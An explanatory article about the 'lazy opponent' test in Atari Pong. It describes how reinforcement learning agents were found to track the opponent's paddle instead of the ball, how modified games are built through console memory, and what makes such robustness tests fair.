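# The lazy opponent test in Atari Pong: what a fall in score shows about what a learned agent has learned

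## How does an agent learn Atari Pong, and how does its opponent move?

The lazy opponent test is an experiment on programs that have learned to play the video game Pong by trial and error. Researchers take a program that easily beats the game's built-in opponent, change the game so that the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the program's paddle, and let the program play again without further training. The change should make the game easier, if it makes any difference, but most of the programs lose heavily. The usual explanation is that they had learned to position their paddle by following the opponent's paddle, which tracks the ball closely, rather than the ball itself. Whether that explanation is right depends on how the game counts points, what information a program gets, and exactly how the opponent moves.

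### The game and its score

Atari released Pong as an arcade machine in 1972. Researchers use a home version from 1977, one of fifty games on a cartridge for the Atari 2600 console. Two paddles, on the left and right sides of the screen, hit a ball back and forth. According to the manual, Atari's *Video Olympics* (1977), paddles move only vertically, a side scores one point when the other side misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins. In the one-player game, the computer controls the left paddle, and the learning program controls the right one in place of a person.

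Where the ball hits the paddle sets the angle of the return. A hit near the middle sends the ball back fairly flat, and the computer can easily reach it, so points come from hits near the paddle's ends. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) say that the paddle is 16 pixels tall and that only the outer 3 pixels at each end produce a shot steep enough to have a good chance of getting past the opponent.

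The program receives a reward of +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. Over a game, these rewards add up to the net score, the program's points minus the opponent's, which papers on Pong normally report. Because the winner always finishes on 21, the net score of a single game determines the final score. A net score of 19 means a 21–2 win, and a net score of −15 means a 6–21 loss. The lowest possible net score is −21.

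Different sets of results can give the same average score. A program averages −15 if it loses every game 6–21, but also if it wins one game 21–0 for every six it loses 0–21. Delfosse and colleagues list an average of −20.7 for a player that presses buttons at random, which means it wins about one point every three games, and 14.6 for a human player.

### How a program learns to play

These programs, called agents, learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of the game, takes an action, receives a reward (in Pong, mostly zero) and observes the next state. It repeats this millions of times, and a learning algorithm uses the record to make actions that led to reward more likely. The agent learns a policy, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. A policy for Pong is a rule of the form "when the screen looks like this,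 move up".

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Delfosse and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and put the average time from the start of a point to its reward at about 60 steps. At that distance a point counts for $0.99^{60}$, or about 0.55, of its full value. This is enough for learning to work, but the signal is sparse. In their measurements, a random player needed about 2,230 steps on average to land a winning shot. The agent gets a reward only when a point ends, and nothing in that reward refers to the ball or to either paddle.

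Researchers almost always run Pong inside the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that emulates Atari 2600 games and passes the screen and the score to a learning program. *OCAtari* (2023), which extends the package, describes it as the most-used framework for evaluating such agents. The Farama Foundation maintains the package, and its documentation page *Pong* describes the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and lists six actions for the agent. Several of these duplicate one another, so in effect the agent can move up, move down or stay put.

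The current standard version of Pong repeats each chosen action for four frames, so the agent makes roughly fifteen decisions per second of play. It also uses "sticky" actions: with a probability of 25%, the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, this randomness is needed because Atari games are entirely deterministic, so an agent could otherwise reach top scores by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. Sticky actions prevent this, but they don't stop an agent from relying on the position of the opponent's paddle, because the opponent keeps following the ball wherever the randomness sends it.

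A single image does not show which way the ball is moving. Most agents therefore receive the last four frames together, shrunk and converted to greyscale, so that a neural network can work out the ball's direction and speed. Researchers call this frame stacking, and they call an agent that takes this kind of input a pixel agent.

Four learning algorithms for pixel agents recur in the experiments on Pong:

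- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates, for each possible action, how much reward will follow, and picks the action with the highest estimate.
- C51 is a descendant of DQN that predicts a whole distribution of possible future rewards where DQN predicts only the average.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far any one update can shift it.
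- IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the game at once and sends it to a central learner.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested all four, with a more complex neural network for IMPALA than for the others. Their agents trained for 200 million frames per game, which is more than 900 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second, so lack of practice is not a plausible explanation for the agents' mistakes.

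Other software detects the objects for an object-centric agent, so the agent does not have to find the ball in an image itself. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents a list of each object's type, size, colour, and position now and a moment earlier, which the OCAtari software reads from the console's memory. They also computed relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects. Other object-centric agents receive an image with the background masked out. An agent that receives the ball's exact coordinates may still not use them, because the list also contains the coordinates of the opponent's paddle, in the same format, and nothing in the reward specifies which of the two to use.

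### The opponent's rule

The opponent's paddle, on the left, follows a fixed script and does not learn. According to Blüml and colleagues, it moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it. Delfosse and colleagues add that it follows the ball with a small delay.

The delay is deliberate. Joe Decuir, who programmed the cartridge, could have made the computer play perfectly, but that would have been no fun. Atari Archive's *Video Olympics*, a history of the game based partly on an interview with Decuir, explains that the script lines up the top of the paddle with the ball but skips this step on every eighth frame. This limits the paddle's overall speed and lets it drift away from the ball, far enough to miss in a long or fast exchange. The paddle lines up again when the ball bounces off a wall. A player can beat it with steep shots or by making the ball move faster than the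 paddle can.

The scripted paddle follows the ball all the time, even while the ball is flying away from it, and this matters more for the lazy opponent test than any other feature of the script. A human player who has just returned a shot might drift back to the middle and wait. Following the ball toward the agent's side gives the scripted opponent no advantage, but it means that the paddle's height indicates the ball's height just when the agent needs that information.

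Delfosse and colleagues measured how closely the two heights agree. They let a random player play for 100,000 frames, recorded the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames, which gives about 10,000 pairs, and computed three standard measures of correlation:

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | how nearly the two heights lie on a straight line | 99.6% |
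| Spearman | the same, using ranks in place of heights | 99.5% |
| Kendall | how often two moments put ball and paddle in the same order | 96.4% |

The Kendall figure is on a different scale from the other two, so its lower value does not by itself mean a weaker relationship. It is the share of pairs of moments in which the ball and paddle heights are in the same order, minus the share in which they are in opposite order. Leaving ties aside, 96.4% means that in about 98 of every 100 pairs of recorded moments, the moment with the higher ball also has the higher paddle.

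With a Pearson correlation of 0.996, predicting the ball's height from the paddle's height leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.996^2}$, or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues use a vertical range of 156 pixels. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the standard deviation would be about 45 pixels and the typical error about 4 pixels, compared with a paddle height of 16 pixels. The script lines up the ball with the top of the paddle rather than the middle, but this constant offset doesn't change the correlation, and an agent can easily learn to correct for it.

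These numbers, though, come from random play, which visits different states from skilled play. A random player misses nearly every ball, so most of the recorded frames probably show a ball that has just come into play and is about to pass the right paddle, with few long exchanges or steep shots. A trained agent wins by hitting shots that leave the opponent's paddle behind, so the correlation is likely to be lower over a whole game of skilled play. It is less clear how much this matters, because the opponent's paddle falls behind mainly when the ball is moving towards it, and the agent has nothing to catch then. When the ball is coming back, the opponent has just hit it, so its paddle must have been level with the ball at that moment. The two probably stay close while the ball returns to the agent, but the published figures do not separate the two directions. The figures do describe the beginning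 of training fairly well, since an untrained agent plays more or less at random.

### Two policies with nearly the same score

Suppose one agent follows the ball, moving up when the ball is above the middle of its own paddle and down when the ball is below. A second agent follows the opponent's paddle by the same rule, after correcting for the offset. Let $b$ be the height of the ball, $e$ the corrected height of the opponent's paddle, and $p$ the height of the agent's own paddle. The two agents choose different actions only when $p$ lies between $b$ and $e$. Otherwise $b$ and $e$ are both above $p$ or both below it, so both rules give the same move.

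Even when the rules disagree, the agent rarely loses a point as a result. If $p$ lies between $b$ and $e$, the agent's paddle is no further from the ball than the opponent's paddle is. Half the agent's paddle is 8 pixels long, so the ball hits the paddle under either rule as long as the gap between $b$ and $e$ is less than 8 pixels. The rough estimate of 4 pixels suggests that it usually is. Both agents then return the ball and collect the same rewards, so an algorithm that learns only from rewards has almost nothing to favor the first agent over the second.

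The word "almost" is needed because an error of a few pixels changes which part of the paddle the ball hits, and the edge strips that produce winning shots are only 3 pixels wide. An agent that aims its shots precisely should gain something from the ball's true position. A neural network can also combine the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle in any proportion, and it can use one to defend and the other to attack. A high score in ordinary Pong is therefore compatible with following the ball, following the opponent's paddle, and many mixtures of the two.

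Following the paddle is a shortcut, a rule that works in training because of a coincidental regularity and fails when that regularity is broken. Here the regularity comes from Decuir's script, which makes the left paddle shadow the ball while the ball is travelling right. The rules of Pong don't require this, and a cartridge with a different script would still be the same game. In the unaltered game the shortcut earns points like any other policy, and it fails only if the opponent's paddle stops tracking the ball. The first agent would then still return shots as before, while the second would line up with a paddle that no longer showed where the ball was.

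## How was it found that Pong agents watch the opponent?

An early description of the shortcut appears in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021), which came from a project to build an interactive display, not to test agents. The display was meant to let a visitor play Pong against a learned agent and see its neural network at work. The standard Atari package accepts input for only one paddle, so Neuwirth and Riley wrote their own Pong. Unlike users of the Atari cartridge, they could change the left paddle's script.

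### A home-made Pong with two opponents

Neuwirth and Riley took the basic design of their small agent from Andrej Karpathy's blog tutorial "Pong from Pixels". The software halved the resolution of each screen, kept only the ball and the paddles, and subtracted the previous frame from the current one. This gave the network a grid of 80 by 96 cells, each containing −1, 0 or 1. A moving object leaves 1s where it has just arrived and −1s where it has just been, so the grid shows its direction and there is no need to stack frames. The network passed the grid through a single layer of 200 neurons and produced probabilities for "up" and "down".

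They trained the network with REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms that adjust a policy directly. The agent played games in batches of ten while the software recorded every screen, action and reward. The algorithm then worked backwards from each point, assigning its reward of +1 or −1 to the preceding actions, discounted by 1% for each step back, and adjusted the network before the next batch.

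Neuwirth and Riley first trained an agent against a "partially-tracking" opponent. This opponent followed the ball while it was coming towards the opponent, and moved up or down at random while the ball travelled to the agent. After 10,000 rounds of training, the agent still could not score more than 15 points in a game. Neuwirth and Riley then switched to a "consistently-tracking" opponent, which followed the ball at all times, as the Atari script does. Against this opponent, agents often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds.

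When Neuwirth and Riley moved an agent trained this way to a game against the partially-tracking opponent, or against a person, it did no better than random button presses. They suggested that it had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to where the ball was. This fits, because the two scripts differ only while the ball is flying towards the agent. It would also explain why training against the partially-tracking opponent was slow. An opponent that wanders at random should be no harder to beat than one that is always in position, but its paddle doesn't help a learner find the ball.

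The evidence is thin, though. Neuwirth and Riley give no scores for the games after the switch and don't say how many agents they tried.

They also report a confound. The network's input contains only differences between frames, so a paddle that stands still disappears from it. This caused poor play whenever either side stayed put, so they removed the option of standing still from both the agent and the scripted opponent. A human player can still hold the paddle in place, however, and the opponent would then vanish from the agent's input, which had hardly ever happened in training. The partially-tracking opponent may have caused a milder form of the same problem. If it chose a new direction at every step, most of its movements would have cancelled out, and little of the paddle would have shown up in the difference image. The agent's collapse could therefore come partly from unfamiliar input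 and partly from losing the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball.

In their follow-up experiment, Neuwirth and Riley enlarged the ball and changed nothing else. The original ball was only 2 pixels across, or about one cell of the grid after the software had halved the image. They guessed that a more visible ball could help the learner in the same way as a paddle that tracked the ball. The resulting agent outscored all their others and could compete with a human player. The new diameter is 6 pixels in the text but 8 in the caption of the training curve.

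Which opponent this agent trained against matters more, and the paper is not explicit about it. It states that experiments used the consistently tracking opponent unless otherwise noted. If that applies here, the shortcut was as available as before, and the agent still learned something that worked without it. That would mean an agent's reliance on the paddle depends partly on how hard the ball is to see. But the paper again gives no scores against people, so we can't tell how much the agent still relied on the shortcut. The researchers also built a version with no opponent, in which balls flew in from the far side at random heights and speeds, but they report no result for it.

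### An agent whose decisions can be read

Three years later, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt came to the same conclusion by another route. Delfosse and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, wanted to build agents whose reasons a person could inspect. They called them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on only quantities with a plain meaning, such as "distance between ball and paddle", so that every later decision has to rest on those quantities. A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages, and a fourth step after training makes the choice readable:

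1. OCAtari supplies the list of objects, which in Pong covers the ball, the two paddles and the two score displays.
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations: distances between objects, their speeds, the point where one object's path will meet another, and so on. The agent learns nothing at this stage.
3. A small network, with two layers of 64 neurons, takes the relations as input and picks an action. The algorithm PPO trains it on the game's rewards.
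4. After training, an algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which means that it builds a tree that imitates the network's choices. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one quantity with one fixed number, and each path through it ends in an action.

The relations are included mainly for the tree. A network can calculate that the ball is 20 pixels above the paddle by subtracting one height from the other, but a tree that tests one number at a time needs the difference in its input. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree-based agents got worse on six of nine Atari games, while agents that kept the network got worse on only one. With the relations, SCoBots were about as good at ordinary Pong (average net score 17.2) as pixel agents trained with the same algorithm (16.4).

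Following the questions down a SCoBot's tree for a given screen shows why it made its move at that moment. Delfosse and colleagues did this for a moment in Pong when the agent moved up. The last question on the path was whether the vertical distance between the opponent's paddle and the agent's own was more than 8 pixels, and the answer was yes. They took this as a sign that the agent was deciding by the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball.

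The second half of that reading goes further than the path supports. A conference poster by Delfosse and colleagues lists the questions on the path. Four concern the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, with thresholds of −3, 63, 72 and 58 pixels, and another concerns the agent's own vertical position. The −3 threshold roughly tests whether the ball is above or below the paddle, so the ball clearly plays some part. The other three thresholds are coarse, since even 58 pixels is more than three times the paddle's length. The question about the opponent uses a much finer threshold of 8 pixels, which is half a paddle and roughly the accuracy an agent needs to hit the ball at all. A more cautious reading is that the ball's position narrowed down the general situation and the opponent's vertical position then determined the move. The path also describes only one kind of moment,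 and the tree it comes from only imitates the network.

Still, the question about the opponent was odd enough that they looked at how the opponent moves, which led them to measure the close correlation between its paddle and the ball. They add that the ball flickers in the Atari image, which might make the paddle a more reliable guide than the ball. Neuwirth and Riley had suspected something similar about their 2-pixel ball.

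### The check with a hidden opponent

A decision path can suggest that an agent relies on the opponent, but testing this requires changing the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues trained three agents of each kind, with different random seeds, on ordinary Pong for 20 million frames. They then tested the agents on two altered games without further training. In one, the opponent played as usual but was invisible. The other used the lazy opponent. An earlier version of the paper describes only the invisible opponent, so the lazy one seems to have been added later.

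With the opponent hidden, both the SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to about the level of random play, losing nearly every point. Agents trained with DQN showed a similar drop, so the effect was not specific to PPO. Three agents of each kind is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the fall covers almost the whole range of possible scores, while the SCoBots' results in the ordinary game varied by only about 2 points. The altered game was still playable, since SCoBots trained without the opponent in their input could play it.

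Neuwirth and Riley reported the shortcut in 2021 and remarked that the Atari opponent tracks the ball constantly. Delfosse and colleagues later described both the shortcut and the opponent's habit as "previously unknown", without citing the earlier paper. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022), which presents an agent that also learns from relations between objects, mentions the opponent's habit too, with a correlation of 0.84 over ten random games. It treats the habit only as a practical problem that makes rewards rare for a beginner, and the remedy was a small extra reward for every moment that the agent stayed in play.

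The omission does not weaken the finding. Two teams reached the same explanation with different game code, networks and training algorithms, apparently without knowing of each other, so the finding is less likely to come from a quirk of one set-up. The 2024 paper adds a test on the standard Atari game, with several agents and with scores.

He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) came close to finding this in *Does DQN really learn?*. They compared an ordinary DQN agent, trained against the Atari script, with agents trained against earlier versions of themselves. The self-trained agents beat the ordinary one easily, with average scores between 15.1 and 20.4. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, saying the ordinary agent had perfected a "kill shot" to the top or bottom of the screen that the scripted opponent can't return, and had learned little else. They didn't consider that the agent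 might be using the opponent's paddle to track the ball. But a self-trained opponent has no particular reason to follow the ball while it is moving away, so in those matches the ordinary agent would also have lost that source of information.

They also used a linear formula to predict where the ball would land from the activity in each network's last layer, at moments up to 30 steps before the ball arrived. The formula explained 41% of the variation in landing position for the ordinary agent, and 55% and 57% for two self-trained agents. This difference is consistent with the ordinary agent following the ball less closely, but more varied training could also produce it.

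### Why importance maps had not shown it

By 2024, researchers had been examining Pong agents for years with importance maps, pictures that mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a widely used way to make them. Their software blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network again and measures how much the output has changed. It repeats this all over the screen. For a patch centred on the point $(i,j)$, the importance is

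$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the original input, $I'_{ij}$ is the input with that patch blurred, and $\pi$ is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions. If blurring the ball changes these scores a lot, the ball lights up on the map.

Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps of their own PPO and DQN agents, and the maps marked the ball and both paddles. Such maps show that an object matters to an agent, but not how the agent uses it. A good player needs the ball in order to hit it, its own paddle in order to steer, and the opponent's paddle in order to aim past it, but an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball would produce much the same map. This is because the formula squares the change in the scores, which keeps the size of the change but discards its direction. The opponent's paddle is therefore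 marked whether the agent moves towards its height, moves away from it, or uses it only to choose an angle.

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, illustrate the problem with a single game position. In ordinary Pong, a PPO agent picks the correct action, and the heatmap suggests that it is trying to send the ball past the opponent. When the opponent is hidden, the agent moves down and misses the ball. TU Darmstadt's web page *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* draws the lesson that "Heatmaps are not enough." Dillies and colleagues go further and call the shortcut undetectable. That seems too strong, because the heatmaps did mark the opponent's paddle, though people had an innocent explanation for it.

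Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut on purpose by adding a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent was most likely to make. They trained some agents to imitate the expert with these hints, and others with random values in the same pixels. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by their behaviour, but the importance maps differed clearly in all three games tested, including Pong. When 31 students compared two agents playing Breakout, another Atari game, 35.5% picked the agent without useful hints as the more robust one, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps. Any importance on the hint pixels is suspicious because they have no proper function in the game, but the opponent's paddle does have one, so importance there could be innocent.

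Earlier maps of Pong agents also looked different from those of 2024. The agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied beat the scripted opponent in more than 95% of games. As the ball approached, the agent's map showed little apart from its own paddle, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by carrying out a precise series of moves, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent. They were right to suspect overfitting, seven years before the hidden-opponent test, but they attributed it to a different mechanism.

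Their map may also have understated the ball's importance. The method blurs only the newest frame, so the agent could still have known the ball's course from its memory of earlier frames. In a preliminary test, they found that memory mattered most just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits this possibility.

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, used Grad-CAM, which derives the map from the network's internal gradients and needs no blurring. They compared two agents. The first had trained for 500,000 frames and averaged a score of about 15, and its maps and movements showed it tracking the ball. The second had trained for at least 40 million frames and won all 100 test games 21–0. It hit the ball once per point, always high and off the wall, then retreated to the lower right corner, and mostly did not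 react to the ball. The identical results suggest that it had memorised a routine, which was possible because that version of the game had no sticky actions. Delfosse and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with their own maps, but their maps mark all three moving objects, which fits poorly with an agent that mostly did not react to the ball.

More recently, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets a map of another Pong agent as showing that it constantly checks the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. Depending on the paper, then, what matters is the agent's own paddle, the ball, all the moving objects, or the opponent and the score. Both the agents' training and the mapping techniques differ, so it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from either.

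Well before the Pong shortcut was discovered, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, criticised the habit of explaining agents by looking at importance maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with any further experiment. They list four statements by Greydanus and colleagues about Pong, including the one about overfitting to the opponent, and mark all four as untested.

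Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim in a form that could be tested by changing the game. Such a claim says that an object is important on the map, so the agent has learned to recognise a certain feature, which leads to a certain behaviour. They tried this on two other Atari games. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its moves. They altered the displayed number in four ways, for instance by fixing it or by replacing it with random values every few steps. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, while the maps stayed nearly the same. With one kind of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in importance was at most 0.27.

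Atrey and colleagues did not test Pong, but their method fits it well. The claim would be that the opponent's paddle matters because the agent has learned to read the ball's height from it and places its own paddle at the same level. Testing this requires separating the opponent's paddle from the ball. Atrey and colleagues also distinguish changes to the pixels alone from changes to the state of the game, and warn that a network may respond unpredictably to images that the game could never produce. By that standard, hiding the opponent is a weaker test than making it lazy, because hiding it changes only the picture. A lazy opponent changes the game itself, and every frame still shows two paddles and a ball.

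## How is a lazy or hidden opponent built, and what makes it a fair test?

The standard Atari package runs the cartridge's original machine code, and researchers have no public source code where they could edit the opponent's script. Neuwirth and Riley avoided the problem by writing their own Pong. The Darmstadt group kept the original game and altered the console's memory during play.

### Changing a game through its memory

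The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, where a game keeps whatever changes during play, such as the ball's position and the score. An emulator can read and overwrite each byte. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that uses this access to make 50 changes to 16 Atari games. Some changes are made once, when a game starts. Others, including the lazy opponent, must be written again at every step because the game's own program would otherwise undo them.

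Before changing a game, a researcher has to know what each memory cell does. Much of this information came from OCAtari, which already read the objects' positions from memory. OCAtari's *Alter RAM while playing* describes how to test a cell by hand by pausing the game, typing in a new value and seeing whether an object has changed colour or moved. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into them all turns every car black.

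Pong is less straightforward because two cells, 21 and 50, contain the height of the opponent's paddle. According to Delfosse and colleagues, writing to cell 50 has no effect because the program does not use the value there and replaces it at the next step. Cell 50 therefore seems to hold a copy. The program does use cell 21, so changing its value moves the paddle. Both cells match the picture during play, so someone who only watched them could not tell which one controls the paddle.

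### Freezing the opponent

The HackAtari paper describes the lazy opponent in words. As pseudocode, the procedure looks roughly like this:

```
at every step:
    x = horizontal position of the ball
    if x > previous_x:              # the ball is moving towards the agent
        write stored_height into cell 21
    else:
        stored_height = value in cell 21
    previous_x = x
```

While the ball travels left, the opponent moves as usual and the toolkit records the height of its paddle. When the opponent hits the ball back to the right, the toolkit begins resetting the paddle to the height it had at that moment. Once the agent returns the ball, the toolkit stops resetting the paddle, and the script makes it follow the ball again.

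Blüml and colleagues (2025) describe the same change but detect the ball's direction from the sign of its horizontal velocity rather than by comparing its position at successive steps. The two methods should agree during a rally, except perhaps for a one-step delay when the ball bounces. They can disagree between points, when the ball jumps from the edge of the screen back to the middle, because comparing positions counts the jump as movement. The disagreement lasts one step and should hardly affect the score.

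Serves could affect it much more. The source code of JAXAtari, a recent, readable rewrite of Atari games, sends the first serve to the opponent and every later one to the side that has just conceded a point. If the cartridge does the same, an agent that loses 6–21 receives the serve in 20 of the 27 points. The opponent has not hit the ball at the start of those points, so it is unclear whether the opponent should stand still. HackAtari's *Modifications*, the toolkit's official list of changes, describes an opponent that does not move "after returning the shot", which would leave it free to follow a serve. The rule in the 2024 paper depends only on the ball's direction, so it would also freeze the opponent during a serve.

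Whether the lazy opponent freezes or follows the serve makes a large difference to an agent that follows the opponent's paddle. In JAXAtari's code, the ball starts level with the opponent's paddle, in the middle of the field, and drifts about 60 pixels up or down before it reaches the agent. If the opponent is frozen, an agent that lines up with it misses the serve. The next serve also goes to the agent, so after conceding one point it loses all the rest. If the opponent follows the serve, the same agent returns it. The written descriptions do not specify which behavior the opponent has, so two versions of the lazy opponent could give the same agent quite different scores.

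The lazy opponent should be about as hard to beat as the ordinary one when the ball is slow, and easier when it is fast. In JAXAtari's code, the opponent's paddle moves 2 pixels in seven frames out of eight, and a ball at the lowest speed takes about 120 frames to travel from the agent's paddle to the opponent's. The opponent can cover 210 pixels in that time, and the field is only 160 pixels high, so it can reach most slow balls from wherever it was standing. When the ball moves twice as fast, the opponent can cover only 105 pixels and will start to miss shots that the ordinary opponent would return.

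However, the frozen paddle is a poor guide to where the ball will arrive. The script lines up the top of the paddle with the ball, and in the same code a hit near the top sends the ball upwards at 2 pixels per frame. Over a crossing of 120 frames, the ball travels 240 pixels vertically, bouncing off the walls, so it usually arrives far above or below where the opponent hit it.

### Hiding the opponent

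A researcher can hide the opponent by painting over its paddle in the image, or by removing the paddle from the list of objects that an object-centric agent receives. HackAtari's hidden opponent works on the detected objects. According to the toolkit's list of changes, it has no effect in the default mode for pixel agents, whose input does not pass through object detection. A researcher who forgets this would be testing a pixel agent on unaltered Pong, and would wrongly conclude that it does not need to see the opponent.

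Removing an object from a list is difficult because a network expects a fixed number of inputs. JAXAtari's list for Pong has 14 numbers: the horizontal position, vertical position, height and width of each paddle and the ball, followed by the two scores. The opponent's four places have to contain something, and software often fills such gaps with zeros. Four zeros describe a paddle of no size in the top left corner of the screen, not a missing opponent. Three of these four numbers never changed in training, so the network could not learn how to respond to other values. Anything calculated from them, such as the distance between the two paddles, will also be wrong.

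An agent could fail the test because the input is unfamiliar, even if it never used the opponent's paddle to find the ball. Erasing the paddle from an image carries a similar risk, since the left side of the screen was never empty in training. For an object list, a milder option is to fill the opponent's entries with an ordinary position that never changes. The input then looks familiar, but the paddle's height gives no information about the ball.

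Hiding the opponent also makes the game slightly harder, because the player has to aim without seeing where the gap is. But the opponent plays exactly as before, so the agent faces the same kinds of shot as in training. The lazy opponent's returns may differ, because it starts moving toward each ball from a different place. Failing against both opponents is therefore better evidence of the shortcut than failing against only one. A strange picture cannot explain the failure against the lazy opponent, and unfamiliar shots are unlikely to explain the failure against the hidden one.

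### Other ways to change Pong

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues presented JAXAtari in *JAXtari* (2026), which spells the name slightly differently. They rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors. A researcher can replace the opponent's movement rule directly in this code, without finding the right memory cell. Their ten changes to Pong include the lazy opponent but not a hidden one. HackAtari offers some changes that JAXAtari lacks, including a drifting ball and an opponent that moves in parallel with the agent.

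The changes are most useful in combination, because some break the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball while others leave it intact:

| Change | Opponent's height as the ball approaches the agent | What a drop in score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy opponent | fixed where it last hit the ball | the agent needs the paddle to track the ball |
| Random opponent | unrelated to the ball | the same, and a motionless paddle is not the cause |
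| Parallel opponent | copies the agent's movements | the agent needs the paddle to track the ball |
| Opponent shifted sideways | still tracks the ball | the unfamiliar picture confuses the agent |
| Agent's paddle shifted sideways | still tracks the ball | the agent relies on exact timing or a familiar picture |
| Score fixed at zero | still tracks the ball | the agent uses the digits on the screen |
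| Drifting ball | still tracks the ball | the agent relies on the usual paths of the ball |

An agent that follows the opponent's paddle should do badly in the first three games and fairly well in the other four, where that paddle is still a good guide to the ball's height. If the agent did badly in all seven, general fragility would explain the results better.

The parallel opponent also allows a more specific prediction about an agent that follows the opponent's paddle. Such an agent compares the opponent's height with its own. If the opponent copies every move the agent makes, the difference never changes, so the agent should either stay where it is or keep going until it reaches a wall. Against a lazy opponent, the same agent should move to the height of the frozen paddle and wait there. A recording of the agent's paddle would show these different movements even if the scores were the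 same.

Some of these changes can affect more of the game than intended. Delfosse and colleagues say only that the random opponent's movement is randomised. If it moves at random all the time, it will miss most balls, leaving few rallies in which to test the agent. Neuwirth and Riley's partially-tracking opponent is a better design because it moves at random only while the ball is travelling to the agent. Fixing the score can also cause a problem, because the base code uses the same two counters for the digits on the screen, the reward and the end of the game at 21 points. Holding the counters at zero, instead of changing only the digits, would keep the game from ever ending.

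JAXtari's standard training set-up also leaves out the randomness of sticky actions, though each game starts with a random wait of up to 30 steps. An agent trained this way may have memorised a routine that any change to the game would upset, whether or not the agent used the opponent's paddle. Changes that leave the paddle tracking the ball are especially useful for checking this, because a memorised routine should fail in some of those games too.

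### What a fair test has to control

Delfosse and colleagues warn in the JAXtari paper that a change to a game can alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes score comparisons ambiguous. The lazy opponent test avoids this to the extent that it meets five conditions.

A fair test should change one thing at a time, but the toolkits make it easy to change several. The example code in JAXAtari's *Basic Usage* switches on the lazy opponent and the sideways shift together, so a drop in score could come from either. Even the lazy opponent alone changes more than the link between paddle and ball, because the paddle also stops moving for long stretches and the opponent starts its next move from an unusual place. Any single change to the opponent's behaviour is likely to have side effects like these, which is a good reason to test several changes separately.

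A fair test keeps the goal the same. In every version in the table, the player still wins a point by getting the ball past the other paddle. Another JAXtari modification does change the goal, by giving the player 2 extra points of reward for speeding up the ball. A trained agent that ignores this bonus has not made a mistake, because it could not have detected the new rule from its input.

The changed game should also be no harder than the original, because added difficulty alone could lower an agent's score. Researchers can check this by reasoning about the rules or by comparing human players' scores in the two games, and the human scores can show that the reasoning was wrong. Delfosse and colleagues tested a version of Atari's Boxing in which the player can punch with only one arm, and people did worse in it than in the ordinary game. A drop in an agent's score there may simply reflect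 the handicap.

The agent must not receive further training on the changed game. If it did, a good score could reflect what it had learned there. In the procedure set out in HackAtari's *Eval Script*, the researcher loads a saved agent and measures its score in the original game, then in the changed one. Researchers call testing without further training zero-shot evaluation.

A fair test also requires that an agent can learn the changed game. Overwriting the game's memory at every step might make the game unwinnable without anyone noticing, or the ball might be too hard for a network to see without the opponent's moving paddle to help it. Researchers can check for these problems by training new agents on the changed game from the start.

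Delfosse and colleagues ran this control in the HackAtari study. They trained pixel agents with PPO on the lazy version for 10 million frames, using three random seeds, and recorded the scores over 30 games:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average net score |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary Pong | ordinary Pong | 16.0 ± 3.4 |
| ordinary Pong | lazy opponent | −12.6 ± 2.4 |
| lazy opponent | lazy opponent | 18.1 ± 4.4 |

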